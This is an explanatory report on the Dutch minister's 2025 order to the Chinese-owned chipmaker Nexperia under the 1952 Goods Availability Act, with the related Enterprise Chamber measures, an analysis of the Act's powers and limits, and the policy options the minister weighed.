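# The Dutch intervention in Nexperia and emergency control of technology and AI firms

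## Nexperia, its owner and the main events

Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer of simple, cheap semiconductor chips, is based in Nijmegen and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, then Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, forbade Nexperia to move assets or knowledge abroad without his permission. He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets a minister give orders about goods to keep them available in war, danger of war or related extraordinary circumstances. No minister had invoked it before. On 1 October a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, and on 4 October China restricted exports from the company's Chinese plants. Managers in Nijmegen now control the factories in Europe, Malaysia and the Philippines but not those in China, and the two sides are suing each other in Dutch and Chinese courts.

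### What Nexperia makes

Nexperia mostly sells discretes, parts that each do one elementary job, unlike processors, which put billions of transistors on one piece of silicon. A discrete might be a transistor that switches a current on and off, or a diode that lets current pass in one direction only. The company also sells small logic chips and protection devices, which lead static shocks away from delicate circuits. Nexperia's *Sustainability Report 2025* ranks the company first in the world in small-signal discretes, the kind that handle weak currents. Its customers put the parts into phones, power tools, household appliances, data servers and cars. Cars matter most for this case, and they use the parts in their lighting, brakes, steering, powertrain and driver assistance.

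Officials call such products "legacy" chips. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament dated 19 November, Karremans described this as an informal name for relatively simple chips with basic functions and little computing power, usually made with older processes, in contrast to the chips in smartphones and AI systems. He also called Nexperia the last producer with capacity in Europe for legacy chips. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Bosch all use older processes in European factories.

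Nexperia (2026) says it ships more than 100 billion products a year. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts its revenue in 2024, the last full year before the split, at $2.06 billion, which works out to an average price of about two US cents per product.

The lack of a two-cent part can still stop a car plant. A car's brake controller is a circuit board with a fixed place for every component. If one diode is missing, the board is useless, so the supplier cannot deliver the controller and the carmaker cannot finish the car. The supplier cannot quickly switch to a similar diode from another manufacturer. Car electronics have to survive years of heat and vibration, so engineers test a substitute, often together with the board it sits on, before they allow it into production. The other manufacturer also needs enough spare capacity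 to make the diode by the million.

This is why Nexperia matters more than its market share suggests. Evertiq puts that share at 9.8 per cent of the company's defined markets in 2025. A carmaker could probably do without Nexperia if it had a year or two to change suppliers, but three weeks of stock would probably not give it enough time. When China blocked the exports in October 2025, the shortage of transistors stalled production lines in the European car industry for several weeks (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

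### Two stages on two continents

Chips of this kind go through two stages of production, which Nexperia carries out thousands of kilometres apart. In front-end production, a factory builds many circuits on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In back-end production, another factory cuts the wafer into separate chips, puts each one in a package with metal contacts, and tests it.

| Site | Stage | Under Nijmegen's control since October 2025? |
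|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, Germany | Front-end (discretes) | Yes |
| Manchester, United Kingdom | Front-end (power transistors) | Yes |
| Seremban, Malaysia | Back-end | Yes |
| Cabuyao, Philippines | Back-end | Yes |
| Dongguan, China | Back-end | No |
| Wuxi, China | Back-end (still installing equipment) | No |

Dongguan, in southern China, was by far the most important of Nexperia's back-end sites. The head of the company's Chinese semiconductor business told Yicai Global that about 70 per cent of shipments came from there before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). That executive represents one side and has a reason to stress the plant's importance, but the Dutch headquarters in Nijmegen has been expanding the Malaysian and Philippine plants as fast as it can to make up for the loss, which also suggests that Dongguan was important.

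A typical part for a German car supplier left Hamburg on a wafer, was packaged in Dongguan, and returned to Europe. The European and Asian plants depended on each other. As Karremans wrote in his November letter, the Asian plants cannot run without European wafers, and customers buy the finished chips, which the Asian plants produce. This arrangement is older than the Chinese ownership. Philips, the Dutch electronics group from which Nexperia descends, opened the Cabuyao factory in 1981 and set up the one in Seremban with Motorola in 1992.

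### From Philips to Wingtech

Philips began making semiconductors in Nijmegen and Hamburg in the early 1950s. In 2006 it spun off its chip division under the name NXP. In 2016 NXP agreed to sell its Standard Products business, which made its cheap components, to two Chinese investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital. JAC Capital was a subsidiary of a state-owned investment company. When the sale closed in February 2017, the business became an independent company called Nexperia, and about 11,000 employees transferred to it.

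The investors soon sold Nexperia to Wingtech, which struck a deal worth $3.6 billion in October 2018 and completed the takeover in 2019. Until then, Wingtech had been known mainly for designing and building smartphones that other companies sold under their own brands. Its shares trade in Shanghai, and Chinese state-owned enterprises and investment funds hold some of them. By one count in 2021, almost 30 per cent of the shares could be traced to the state.

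Wingtech does not hold Nexperia directly. The chain of ownership, leaving out some intermediate companies near the top, runs like this:

**Wingtech** (Shanghai-listed) → **Yuching Holding** (Hong Kong) → **Nexperia Holding B.V.** (Netherlands) → **Nexperia B.V.** (Netherlands) → factories, laboratories and sales offices in Europe, Asia and the Americas

"B.V." marks a Dutch private limited company. Nearly every later move in the dispute targets a specific link in this ownership chain. Nexperia Holding B.V. is the parent of the whole group, and Yuching's votes in it gave Wingtech control. Nexperia B.V. is the registered owner of the patents and trademarks that the group uses worldwide, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). A Dutch minister or judge can easily take action against both companies. The Chinese factories belong to subsidiaries further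 down the chain. Dutch decisions have much less effect on these subsidiaries because their buildings, staff and local courts are in China.

Five of those subsidiaries have operated outside Nijmegen's control since October 2025. Nexperia still formally owns them but has removed them from its accounts. The group had 12,521 employees at the end of 2024 and, without the five, 8,574 a year later. In Dutch sources from after October 2025, "Nexperia" normally means the part that Nijmegen still runs. Chinese sources sometimes use the same name for the other part, so a report that "Nexperia" has rebuilt its supply chain can refer to either one.

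Foreign governments had worried about Nexperia's ownership for some years. In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia, on national security grounds, to give up at least 86 per cent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, and an American company later bought the plant. The United States used export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology out of a country or to certain buyers. Their traditional purpose is to stop the spread of weapons and dangerous technologies. Karremans defined them the same way in his first letter to parliament on the case, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 14 October.

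On 2 December 2024, the US Department of Commerce put Wingtech on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. This affiliates rule applied to Nexperia immediately because Wingtech owns all of it. The US suspended the rule for one year in November 2025. China's measure of 4 October 2025 was also an export control, but an unusual one because it applied to a single company. It required Nexperia's Chinese sites to have a licence to deliver chips to customers.

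### The people and the court

Zhang Xuezheng founded Wingtech in 2006, after working as an engineer at STMicroelectronics, and was Nexperia's chief executive until the court suspended him, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. He was also a director of both Dutch companies. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) still describes him as Wingtech's controlling shareholder. The Minister accused him of moving money, technology and production equipment to his own foreign company outside the group. His lawyers have described him in court as a successful entrepreneur caught in difficult geopolitics.

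Three of Zhang's senior colleagues challenged him from inside the company. Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech's Control of Dutch Unit* names them as Ruben Lichtenberg, the chief legal officer; Stefan Tilger, the chief financial officer; and Achim Kempe, the chief operating officer. Tilger has been interim chief executive since October 2025, so Nexperia's public statements since then come from the people who brought the case against Zhang. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes either from those statements or from the stock exchange filings of Wingtech, which Zhang founded.

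The three executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. In an inquiry procedure under Dutch law, the chamber can order an investigation of a company and later decide whether there was mismanagement. While the case is running, it can also take temporary steps, called immediate measures, such as suspending a director or transferring shares to an administrator. At Nexperia, it suspended a director and gave Guido Dierick, an outsider, a seat with a decisive vote on the boards of both Dutch companies. It also transferred all but one of Yuching's shares in Nexperia Holding to a share administrator, who holds and votes them for the time being while Yuching remains the owner. Drimble's *Wingtech nodigt beheerders chipmaker Nexperia uit in China* identifies the administrator as the lawyer Arnold Croiset van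 Uchelen.

The Minister's order and the court's measures were separate, although they came a day apart and many people outside the Netherlands took them for a single seizure of the company. The order let the Minister block certain decisions, while the judges removed Zhang and took away Wingtech's votes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal wrote in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its February 2026 ruling, that the Minister's order had played no role in that decision.

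### Main events, September 2025 to November 2026

The dates up to February 2026 come from Nexperia's chronology and the Minister's two letters, except that of the Supreme Court appeal, which Just Auto reported. Dates from May 2026 onwards come from Evertiq and, for Nexperia's claim for damages, Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

- **30 September 2025:** The Minister issues the order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act.
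- **1 October 2025:** Three Nexperia executives petition the Enterprise Chamber, which suspends Zhang the same day without first hearing Wingtech.
- **4 October 2025:** China makes deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites subject to an export licence.
- **7 October 2025:** After a hearing the day before, the Enterprise Chamber suspends Zhang for the duration of the case, appoints Dierick and places the shares under administration.
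- **12 October 2025:** News of the order gets out through third parties, and the Minister confirms it publicly.
- **19 November 2025:** The Minister suspends the order.
- **26 November 2025:** Wingtech appeals to the Dutch Supreme Court against the rulings of 1 October.
- **11 February 2026:** The Enterprise Chamber orders an investigation of Nexperia and keeps its immediate measures in place.
- **May 2026:** Wingtech sues Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion.
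- **August 2026:** A court in Dongguan freezes Nexperia's stakes in its five Chinese subsidiaries.
- **4 November 2026:** Wingtech discloses that Nexperia is suing it and Zhang in Amsterdam for $2 billion.
- **11 November 2026:** The Enterprise Chamber orders Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors.

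## What the Goods Availability Act lets a minister order

The order to Nexperia rests on the Goods Availability Act, an early Cold War law of fourteen short articles. Queen Juliana sent the bill to the lower house of the Dutch parliament on 29 January 1952, together with three others. Her covering message, the Tweede Kamer's *Koninklijke Boodschap* (1952), lists the other three as bills on protecting the population, on the emergency workers who would do so, and on evacuation.

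The *Memorie van Toelichting*, the government's memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, gives the reasons for the fourth bill. Under a law of 1939, officials preparing for war could demand information from companies, inspect their books and make them hold certain stocks. If officials wanted much more than that, they had to requisition the goods, which meant the State took them into its own use or ownership, paid for them, and had to store and look after them. If officials put this off, the goods might be gone by the time the country needed them. The new law filled this gap by letting a minister leave goods with their owner but stop the owner from moving them, altering them or using them up.

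Ministers expected the Goods Availability Act to be temporary. They planned to revise the requisition rules before 15 February 1953 and then rewrite or repeal the act. Seven decades later, it was still in force and had never been used.

Municipalities were renting parts of buildings as civil defence command posts and hoped to take over the rest in an emergency. Some MPs asked for a wider Article 2 to help them. Ministers refused in April 1952, writing that the Act could stop an owner from altering the rest of the building but that taking it over would require a requisition law. Their reply is printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Bescherming van de bevolking, enz*, a file of parliamentary papers on the four bills.

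### When a minister may act

Under Article 2 of the original Act, published in the Staatsblad (the official gazette of laws) as *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), any minister may give an order. The main condition is that he judges it necessary to keep goods available in war, in danger of war, or in extraordinary circumstances related to or connected with these. Because the law leaves this judgement to the minister, a Dutch court would normally ask only whether a minister could reasonably have reached it.

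Every order also needs the agreement of the Minister of Economic Affairs, which gives some protection against rash orders by other ministers. It offered no protection in the Nexperia case because Karremans, who issued the order, was himself the Minister of Economic Affairs.

In 1952, MPs asked whether the government would have to proclaim a state of war or danger of war before using the Goods Availability Act. Ministers replied that it would not. The Netherlands was not under attack, but they thought the general tension of the Cold War was enough for them to use the powers as soon as the law took effect. *Bevoegdhedenschema 9 schaarste algemeen*, a chart of emergency powers from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), lists requisitioning as a power that a royal decree must first activate. The Goods Availability Act, by contrast, requires no decree, no vote in parliament and no prior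 permission from a judge, so a minister can use it immediately.

### Which goods, and whose

The 1952 definition of goods covers all things, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible. Ministers included intangible things to give the law the widest possible reach. A chip factory, a stock of wafers and a patent all count as goods.

It is less clear whether the Act covers know-how. The modern Dutch Civil Code defines the same word, *goederen*, as all physical things and all property rights, and an engineer's knowledge of how to run a production line is neither. The Act's older definition is broader, since a court could well call a secret process an intangible thing. This matters for Nexperia because the Minister wanted to keep knowledge as well as machines in Europe, and it would matter even more for an AI company's model weights.

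An order can go to anyone who owns, possesses or uses the goods or holds them on some other basis. At Nexperia that means the Dutch companies and their subsidiaries, which own the patents, machines and stocks. It excludes Zhang, who as a director held none of these things himself, and Wingtech, which owns shares several companies up the chain but none of the machines in Hamburg. No article lets a minister suspend a director. The law therefore gave Karremans hardly any option but to aim the order at the Nexperia group. He told parliament that he had aimed it at the group and not at Zhang or any other individual, as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs letter of November 2025 records.

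If the holder passes on goods that are under an order, the order also binds the new holder, and the old holder must tell the new one about it.

### The four kinds of order

Article 2 lists what a minister can tell a holder to do:

- (a) Leave a good as it is. The holder may not change the good, its condition, its location or its use without written permission, and may not let others do so. The minister can forbid every change or only certain ones.
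- (b) Change a good. The holder must make the changes that the order describes, or let the minister's people make them.
- (c) Keep a good. The holder may not consume or process it without written permission.
- (d) Maintain a good properly.

The minister relied almost entirely on limb (a) at Nexperia. An order under this limb is like freezing a bank account, but it can also cover how a company uses its assets.

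Limb (c) lets a minister forbid a company to consume or process goods, but the government wrote in the Tweede Kamer memorandum that a minister could not use Article 2 to order anyone to do so. For example, a minister could stop a company from using up its silicon wafers but could not make it turn them into chips. Parliament meant the law to preserve goods and left directing production to other laws.

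Parliament has since amended the Act, in 1955 and 1962. The later amendment, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (1962), added Article 2a, which lets a minister preparing an order require a holder to hand over a good temporarily so that officials can examine its condition or suitability. It also created a separate article for the existing rule that orders for military defence take priority over those of other ministers. The version now in force keeps the four original kinds of order.

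### Orders that reach abroad

A minister can order a holder to comply at a place outside the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The Nexperia order depended on this provision because all of the company's factories are in other countries.

The ministers of 1952 had a more modest reach in mind. In the memorandum, they gave the examples of goods at sea and goods that had reached a foreign port, and added that an order might need the foreign government's cooperation to have force there. A Dutch minister can therefore demand compliance in Hamburg or Dongguan, but Dutch law alone does not allow inspectors to enter a factory in either city.

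The order bound the Dutch companies, and in practice it took effect in the subsidiaries only if they followed instructions from those companies' directors. The five Chinese subsidiaries stopped following those instructions in October 2025.

### Delivery without publication

An order under the Act can be general, covering everyone who holds a certain kind of goods, or special, addressed to a particular holder. A general order must appear in the Staatscourant, the daily government gazette. A special order need only be delivered to the holder or the holder's address. If the minister considers this impossible, the order goes to the mayor of the place where the goods are located.

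The Minister could therefore keep the order to Nexperia out of the newspapers until 12 October. The one public trace was his decree appointing inspectors under the Act, the *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025), which the gazette, the Staatscourant, printed on 1 October. The decree does not mention Nexperia, but nobody had ever used the Act before, so a reader might have wondered why the ministry needed inspectors.

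### Inspection, force and punishment

The inspectors come from the ministry's economic security supervision department, which already handled investment screening and supervised sanctions on Russian and Belarusian owners of unlisted Dutch companies. The Minister signed the decree on 30 September but made it effective from 1 August. Its explanatory note contains no reason for the backdating. Perhaps officials had been preparing since the summer and wanted legal authority for what they had already done, or the date matches an internal reorganisation.

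Inspectors can demand any documents they need and enter any premises, with police help if necessary. They need a special written mandate from a minister to enter a home against the occupant's wishes. People with a professional duty of secrecy, such as lawyers, may withhold the papers that duty covers. The drafters emphasized regular checks because they feared the goods might disappear before anyone investigated an offence.

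If a holder disobeys, the minister can undo the breach at the holder's expense. Officials may use the holder's machines, plant and vehicles, and its staff must help. Except in urgent cases, the minister must first send a written warning. He can collect the costs without going to court, but the company has thirty days to contest the bill, and doing so suspends collection. For example, if Nexperia had packed laboratory equipment in Nijmegen for shipment to China, officials could have made its employees unpack the equipment and put it back.

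Deliberately disobeying an order is a crime. In 1952 it carried up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 guilders (about €45,000 at the euro conversion rate). For negligence the maximum was six months or 10,000 guilders. Dutch criminal law now sets fines by category, so the guilder amounts are mainly of historical interest. After MPs noticed that the bill had no provision for offences by companies, ministers added one under which prosecutors were to charge whoever had given the instruction or had actually been in charge. A director who told staff to carry out a forbidden transfer would therefore have risked prison.

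### Compensation

The State must compensate holders for any loss an order causes, under rules the government sets by decree. The minister and the holder first try to agree on an amount. If they fail, the holder receives a signed statement of the State's offer and the holder's claim, and has two months to apply to a special commission, whose decision is final. In 1952 some MPs doubted that a commission appointed by the Crown would be independent enough, and ministers answered that they intended to involve the judiciary.

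The holders here are the Nexperia companies. Wingtech is a shareholder and holds none of the goods itself, so it is doubtful that it could claim under these articles. It is also unclear whether a holder's loss from Chinese export restrictions would count as caused by the Dutch order, since a foreign government's decision came between the order and the loss.

### What the order required of Nexperia

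The ministry has not published the order. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Government intervention*, describes a measure lasting at most one year that barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel without permission. In the November letter, the Minister added that ordinary production in all the factories and all exports could and had to continue.

The Minister did not have to explain publicly which part of Article 2 supported each instruction. The table below is an attempt to match them.

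| Element of the order | Likely basis in Article 2 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to assets | (a), condition and location | Well |
| No changes to intellectual property | (a), applied to intangible goods | Well for a change of use, less clearly for a sale |
| No changes to operations | (a), use | Well for moving a production line, badly for purely commercial decisions |
| No changes to staff | None directly; at a stretch (a) or (d) | Doubtful |
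| Production and exports to continue | An exception to the ban under (a) | Well as an exception, doubtful as a command |
| Compliance by the group worldwide | Paragraph 2, place of compliance | Well on paper, but local authorities may have to cooperate |
| One year at most | Paragraph 2, time of compliance | Well; the Act itself sets no maximum |

Staff decisions fit the Act worst, because employees are not goods. The Minister could argue that a machine without trained operators is not available in any useful sense, so dismissing the operators changes the machine's use or leaves it without maintenance. He had some reason for concern, because the Enterprise Chamber provisionally found that Zhang had improperly tried to dismiss employees, including European researchers. The argument might well cover a plan to dismiss most of the engineers at Hamburg, but it would not cover the appointment of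 a sales manager. The Act addresses staff only in Article 8, which requires employees to help undo a breach.

The ban on transferring patents is more open to legal challenge than it looks. Limb (a) forbids changes to a good, its condition, its location or its use, and a change of owner is not obviously any of these. Article 2 also provides that new owners take over the duties in the order, which could suggest that the drafters meant goods under an order to remain saleable. The Minister can reply that this rule covers only sales he has permitted, or that a patent transferred to Zhang's own foreign company would be put to a different use and so fall within limb (a). The second reply seems better to me, but only because it starts from the purpose of the transfer.

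The instruction to keep producing is unproblematic if it merely exempted ordinary production from the Minister's ban. If he meant it as a command, it conflicted with the 1952 memorandum, which ruled out orders to process goods. He could still achieve most of the same effect through limb (a), because shutting down a production line changes its use and therefore needs permission. But on this reading he could not order Nexperia to make more chips, or to make them for particular customers.

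### Can a chief executive's misconduct justify the order?

The main legal objection is that the Minister had no power to act, because a minister may use the Act only in war, danger of war or related extraordinary circumstances. In September 2025 the Netherlands was at peace. The trouble at Nexperia was that its chief executive was allegedly moving money and technology to a company of his own, which on this view may be a matter for company law or the police but has nothing to do with war.

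The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) contrasts the law's original purpose of handling national emergencies with its use over governance shortcomings at one company. MPs later asked Karremans which objective criteria he had used to decide that the condition in Article 2 was met.

The objection is right about Zhang, because boardroom self-dealing, even on a large scale, is not a circumstance related to war. But the objection also depends on the war or related circumstance having to exist already when the minister acts, and the history of the text counts against that reading.

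An earlier version of the bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigd Ontwerp van Wet*, put the words about war outside the clause on necessity. Read literally, it let a minister give orders in case of war, if he thought them necessary to keep goods available. On 13 May 1952 the government moved a dash to bring those words inside the clause, in an amendment printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Bescherming van de bevolking, enz*. Under the amended wording, a minister may give orders if he thinks them necessary to keep goods available in case of war, so he can act before a war to prepare for it. The government changed the opening recital in the same direction, from *in geval van* to *voor het geval van*, roughly from "in case of" to "against the event of".

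The committee handling the bill called these changes drafting improvements in its report to the Tweede Kamer, so they may not have altered the bill's meaning. If they didn't, the earlier text was probably about preparation too. The government had presented the bill as a supplement to a law on preparing for war, and a law against the disappearance of goods would be of little use if ministers had to wait for the war before applying it.

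The ministers' reply of April 1952 is more awkward for Karremans. They described the Act as applicable in extraordinary circumstances related to war, which suggests that it cannot be used in ordinary times. But the threshold cannot have been high, since they thought the circumstances of 1952 met it. The circumstances of 2025 probably meet it too, with Russia at war in Ukraine and European governments rearming.

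Karremans's ministry reads the Act as a law about preparation. The explanatory note to the decree on inspectors, published in the Staatscourant, describes a power to give orders "in preparation for emergencies", and the ministry expected its own orders to concern economic security as a part of national security. The MPs who questioned Karremans quoted the condition in the same modern words. That wording weakens the objection further, because preparing for an emergency means acting before it arrives.

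The Minister's case is weaker on the link between Nexperia's chips and an emergency. Asked about his criteria, he answered in a Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs document of December 2025 that he had received concrete indications of acts by the chief executive that directly endangered production, knowledge and intellectual property in Europe, and with them the availability of crucial chips. This explains why the chips might have become scarce, but not what kind of emergency Europe would need them in. The Dutch government's first public announcement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), did give the aim as preventing the goods from becoming unavailable "in an emergency", but the November letter dwells on the security of supply for European industry and the resilience of the economy. Parliament did not write the Act to prevent peacetime shortages that are merely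 expensive, such as a shortage of diodes for family cars.

The Minister could fill this gap fairly easily. Armies need vehicles and radios, which need simple chips, and Europe would badly need the Hamburg factory if a war cut off its Asian suppliers. Loyens & Loeff mentions defence among the sectors at risk. If the Minister made this argument, a court that gave him the usual latitude would probably uphold the ban on moving machines and patents. It would find it harder to uphold the parts of the order that cover more than goods.

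### Objection and appeal

No known court ruling addresses these questions. A company that receives an order from a Dutch minister can normally object to the ministry within six weeks and, if the ministry rejects the objection, appeal to an administrative court. For an order of 30 September, the six weeks would have ended around 11 November 2025, about a week before the Minister suspended the order.

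It is unclear whether anyone lodged such an objection. The well-known cases before the Enterprise Chamber and the Supreme Court concern measures the Enterprise Chamber itself ordered, so their outcome does not settle whether the minister's order was lawful. Nexperia was the obvious party to object, but the executives who ran it from 1 October had asked the court to remove Zhang and had little reason to fight an order that protected the company from him. Wingtech had strong reason to object, but as a shareholder it might first have had to persuade an administrative court that its interest was direct enough, because Dutch administrative judges often turn away parties affected only through their stake in a company.

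In written questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), MPs asked what other instruments the Minister had considered, how he justified the order as proportionate given the disruption of chip supplies, and why he had kept it in force for so long after the Enterprise Chamber intervened. The last question is the strongest, because once the court had suspended Zhang and placed the shares under administration, the person whose conduct had prompted the order could no longer direct the company. The Minister could answer that the court's measures were provisional and might end at short notice, but he relied on the same measures when he suspended the order in November, six weeks after the judges had confirmed them.

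Wingtech and the Chinese government made their demands in public instead. Caixin's *Wingtech Demands Return of Nexperia Control After Dutch Freeze Pause* (2025) reports that Wingtech found the suspension insufficient and accused the Dutch government of taking an active part in the legal actions through which it had lost control. A month later, China's commerce ministry called for the immediate revocation of the order, according to Xinhua's *China urges Netherlands to revoke administrative order concerning Nexperia* (2025). A suspended order, unlike a revoked one, still exists, and the Minister kept one duty in force, which required Nexperia to inform him when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

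### Supervision or control

In his November letter, Karremans wrote that the order made the State a supervisor, able to assess decisions that might harm the public interest and to stop them where necessary. He said it was expressly not a takeover, though much of the press had described it as one. Silicon Canals ran the headline *Dutch govt takes control of Nexperia*, and Caixin's *China’s Wingtech Loses Control of Chip Unit After Dutch Government Freezes Operations* (2025) gave a similar description from the owner's side.

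He was right about ownership and management. The government said in 1952 that an order transfers no rights to the State, and the Act does not let a minister appoint directors, vote shares, set a strategy or collect profits. Wingtech lost its votes and its chief executive through the separate court case, which some accounts conflated with the order. For example, *Ingreep bij Nexperia lijkt paniekvoetbal* ("Nexperia intervention looks like panicky football"; Appels, 2025), a sceptical Dutch commentary, treats the sidelining of Zhang and the removal of the shares as one intervention by the ministry with the court's consent.

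But "supervisor" is too mild a word. A supervisor usually watches and steps in when something goes wrong, whereas limb (a) requires the company to get written permission before it makes any change the order covers, so a change cannot go ahead if the ministry does not answer. Appels wrote that the ministry had to approve all important decisions, which is close to the truth if the order really covered assets, intellectual property, operations and staff. European merger law has a similar concept. It treats a lasting power to block a company's strategic decisions, such as its budget or the choice of its top managers, as a form of control, even when the holder cannot push through any decision of its own.

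The Minister's power over Nexperia was temporary and covered only changes, so he had less control than an owner would. He also could not use it to remove Zhang. Under the order alone, Zhang would have remained chief executive with the support of Yuching's votes, though the ministry could have refused his requests.

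## Deciding whether and when to intervene

Karremans turned to the Act only after his ministry had spent almost two years trying to settle its worries about Nexperia by agreement. The company had asked for the talks late in 2023, when it came to the ministry for help. The British government had made it give up the Newport factory, the German government had shut it out of a large European subsidy programme, and customers and suppliers were asking about its Chinese owner. Karremans told parliament about this request on 4 December 2025, in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*.

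### Almost two years of talks

The two sides discussed ways to reduce concerns about Chinese ownership. Nexperia would get an independent supervisory board to oversee its managers, and a policy on security and integrity. Wingtech would give up its 100 per cent control by selling a substantial minority stake. The first talks took place in December 2023, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025), a set of MPs' questions with the Minister's answers.

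All of this was voluntary. Some of the options also needed Beijing's consent, so Dutch officials began talking to the Chinese authorities in July 2025. Karremans, who met Zhang in person, told MPs that the talks had been constructive and brisk at first but had not led to real progress. No published account mentions a deadline or what the ministry planned to do if the company did not act.

The time pressure came from Washington. After the US put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, Nexperia had reason to fear that the restrictions would be extended to Wingtech's subsidiaries. The governance changes were meant to prevent that, according to *The Minister Steps In* (2025) by the law firm BUREN. Dassen, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, said American officials warned the Dutch in June 2025 that Zhang had no future as chief executive. Karremans confirmed that the two governments had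 talked that summer. On 29 September, the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to subsidiaries.

Zhang stood to lose most from the deal the ministry wanted. It would have put independent supervisors above him, diluted the stake held by the company he had founded and, if the Americans got what they wanted, cost him his job. BUREN reads the court's ruling as showing that he had stopped cooperating with changes already agreed.

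### What the ministry learned in September

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs received the first reports of the transfers to Zhang's own company on 18 September 2025, and more over the next few days. In a timeline sent to parliament on 2 December, the ministry wrote that the shareholder had supported the changes behind these transfers, and that there were advanced plans to close the European factories and laboratories, or sharply reduce their importance, once enough had moved. Karremans added in the debate that a transfer of the patent portfolio was being prepared.

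He has not published the evidence. He told MPs that he had seen it himself and found it very convincing, but that publishing it might endanger sources. He also noted that the Enterprise Chamber had reached the same conclusion almost immediately. The chamber's conclusion supports his, because judges examined the matter separately, but it may not be fully independent. The chamber first acted on papers from Nexperia's own executives, and people inside the company are also the most likely source of the ministry's reports.

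Van der Lee, an MP for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, accepted that the company was in danger but doubted that the chip supply was. Other manufacturers make similar parts, he said, and nothing suggested that Europe was about to run out. Karremans answered that as long as Europe makes the wafers and Asia packages them, each side needs the other and has a reason to keep delivering. If Europe lost the wafer factories too, he argued, it would depend entirely on outsiders. He wrote in his answers of 19 December (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*) that the Act requires only an imaginable emergency, not a specific one already in sight, and gave the supply failures of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

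Van der Lee was probably right that the shortage the Minister feared was not near, but the transfers were urgent because they would be hard to reverse. A company can sign over a patent in an afternoon, and a Dutch court would struggle to get it back from an owner in China. If the reports were accurate, the Minister had to act before the transfers were complete.

### The choices open to the Minister

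**More negotiation** would have required few resources and provoked nobody, but the ministry would have been negotiating with the man it suspected. Karremans said that Zhang had chosen another route behind the ministry's back. More talks would have given him more time, and mentioning the evidence would have given him a reason to hurry. Talks could still be useful, but only if something else stopped the transfers in the meantime.

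The Dutch government could not use the Vifo Act to intervene in Nexperia in September 2025. The act lets it screen investments, mergers and takeovers, but the alleged transfers came from inside the company, so there was no deal to screen. The ministry also could not review Wingtech's 2019 purchase of Nexperia, because the act, which came into force in June 2023, reaches back only to September 2020. BUREN notes that the minister had only eight months to call in deals already completed.

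Even a recent takeover might have fallen outside the Vifo Act, which covers vital providers, operators of business campuses and certain sensitive technologies. In 2022 Nexperia bought Nowi, a technology company in Delft. The ministry reviewed the purchase and concluded on 27 November 2023, a year after the deal, that the law did not cover Nowi. By then Nexperia was well into merging the two businesses. The government now plans to add AI, biotechnology and sensor technology to the law's list of sensitive technologies.

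Dassen proposed that ministers look for a power to intervene in any company facing serious geopolitical risks, regardless of when it was taken over. Karremans advised MPs to vote against this. He said that parliament had deliberately limited the retroactive reach of the Vifo Act to protect legal certainty and the investment climate, and that reviews of older deals would not survive in court. Without such a power, the government has no ordinary tool for companies that changed hands before September 2020, so the Goods Availability Act remains the fallback.

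Van der Lee preferred **leaving it to the directors and the court**. The Enterprise Chamber could suspend Zhang and take away Wingtech's votes, neither of which the Minister could do. A ruling by independent judges would also have looked less like an act of state. He argued that the Minister could still have used the Act afterwards if the judges did too little.

Karremans replied that he could not be sure whether or when the directors would go to court, or what the judges would decide. He said a suspension normally takes some weeks and had never before been granted within a day of the petition. He added that the judges would consider only the company's interests, that he could not bring a case himself, and that under the rule of law he could not press a director to bring one. He did not mention that Dutch company law lets a public prosecutor, the advocate-general at the court of appeal, ask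 for an inquiry on grounds of public interest. The prosecutor would have needed time to prepare a petition and might have refused, so this was not a realistic option for late September, but the ministry could have explored it during the talks.

How good Van der Lee's option was depends on what Karremans knew about the directors' plans. If he expected a petition within a day or two, he could have kept a signed order ready and waited, but if he expected none, waiting meant leaving the company to Zhang. The three executives filed their petition the day after the order. Lawyers can hardly prepare such a case overnight, so work on it had probably begun before the order. Asked whether he had spoken to the directors about this, Karremans said he could not comment publicly, partly because of the directors' own interests. When another MP suggested that he could not have suspected a petition, Karremans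 corrected him and said he had not known for certain. He thought it possible that the order had encouraged the directors to act.

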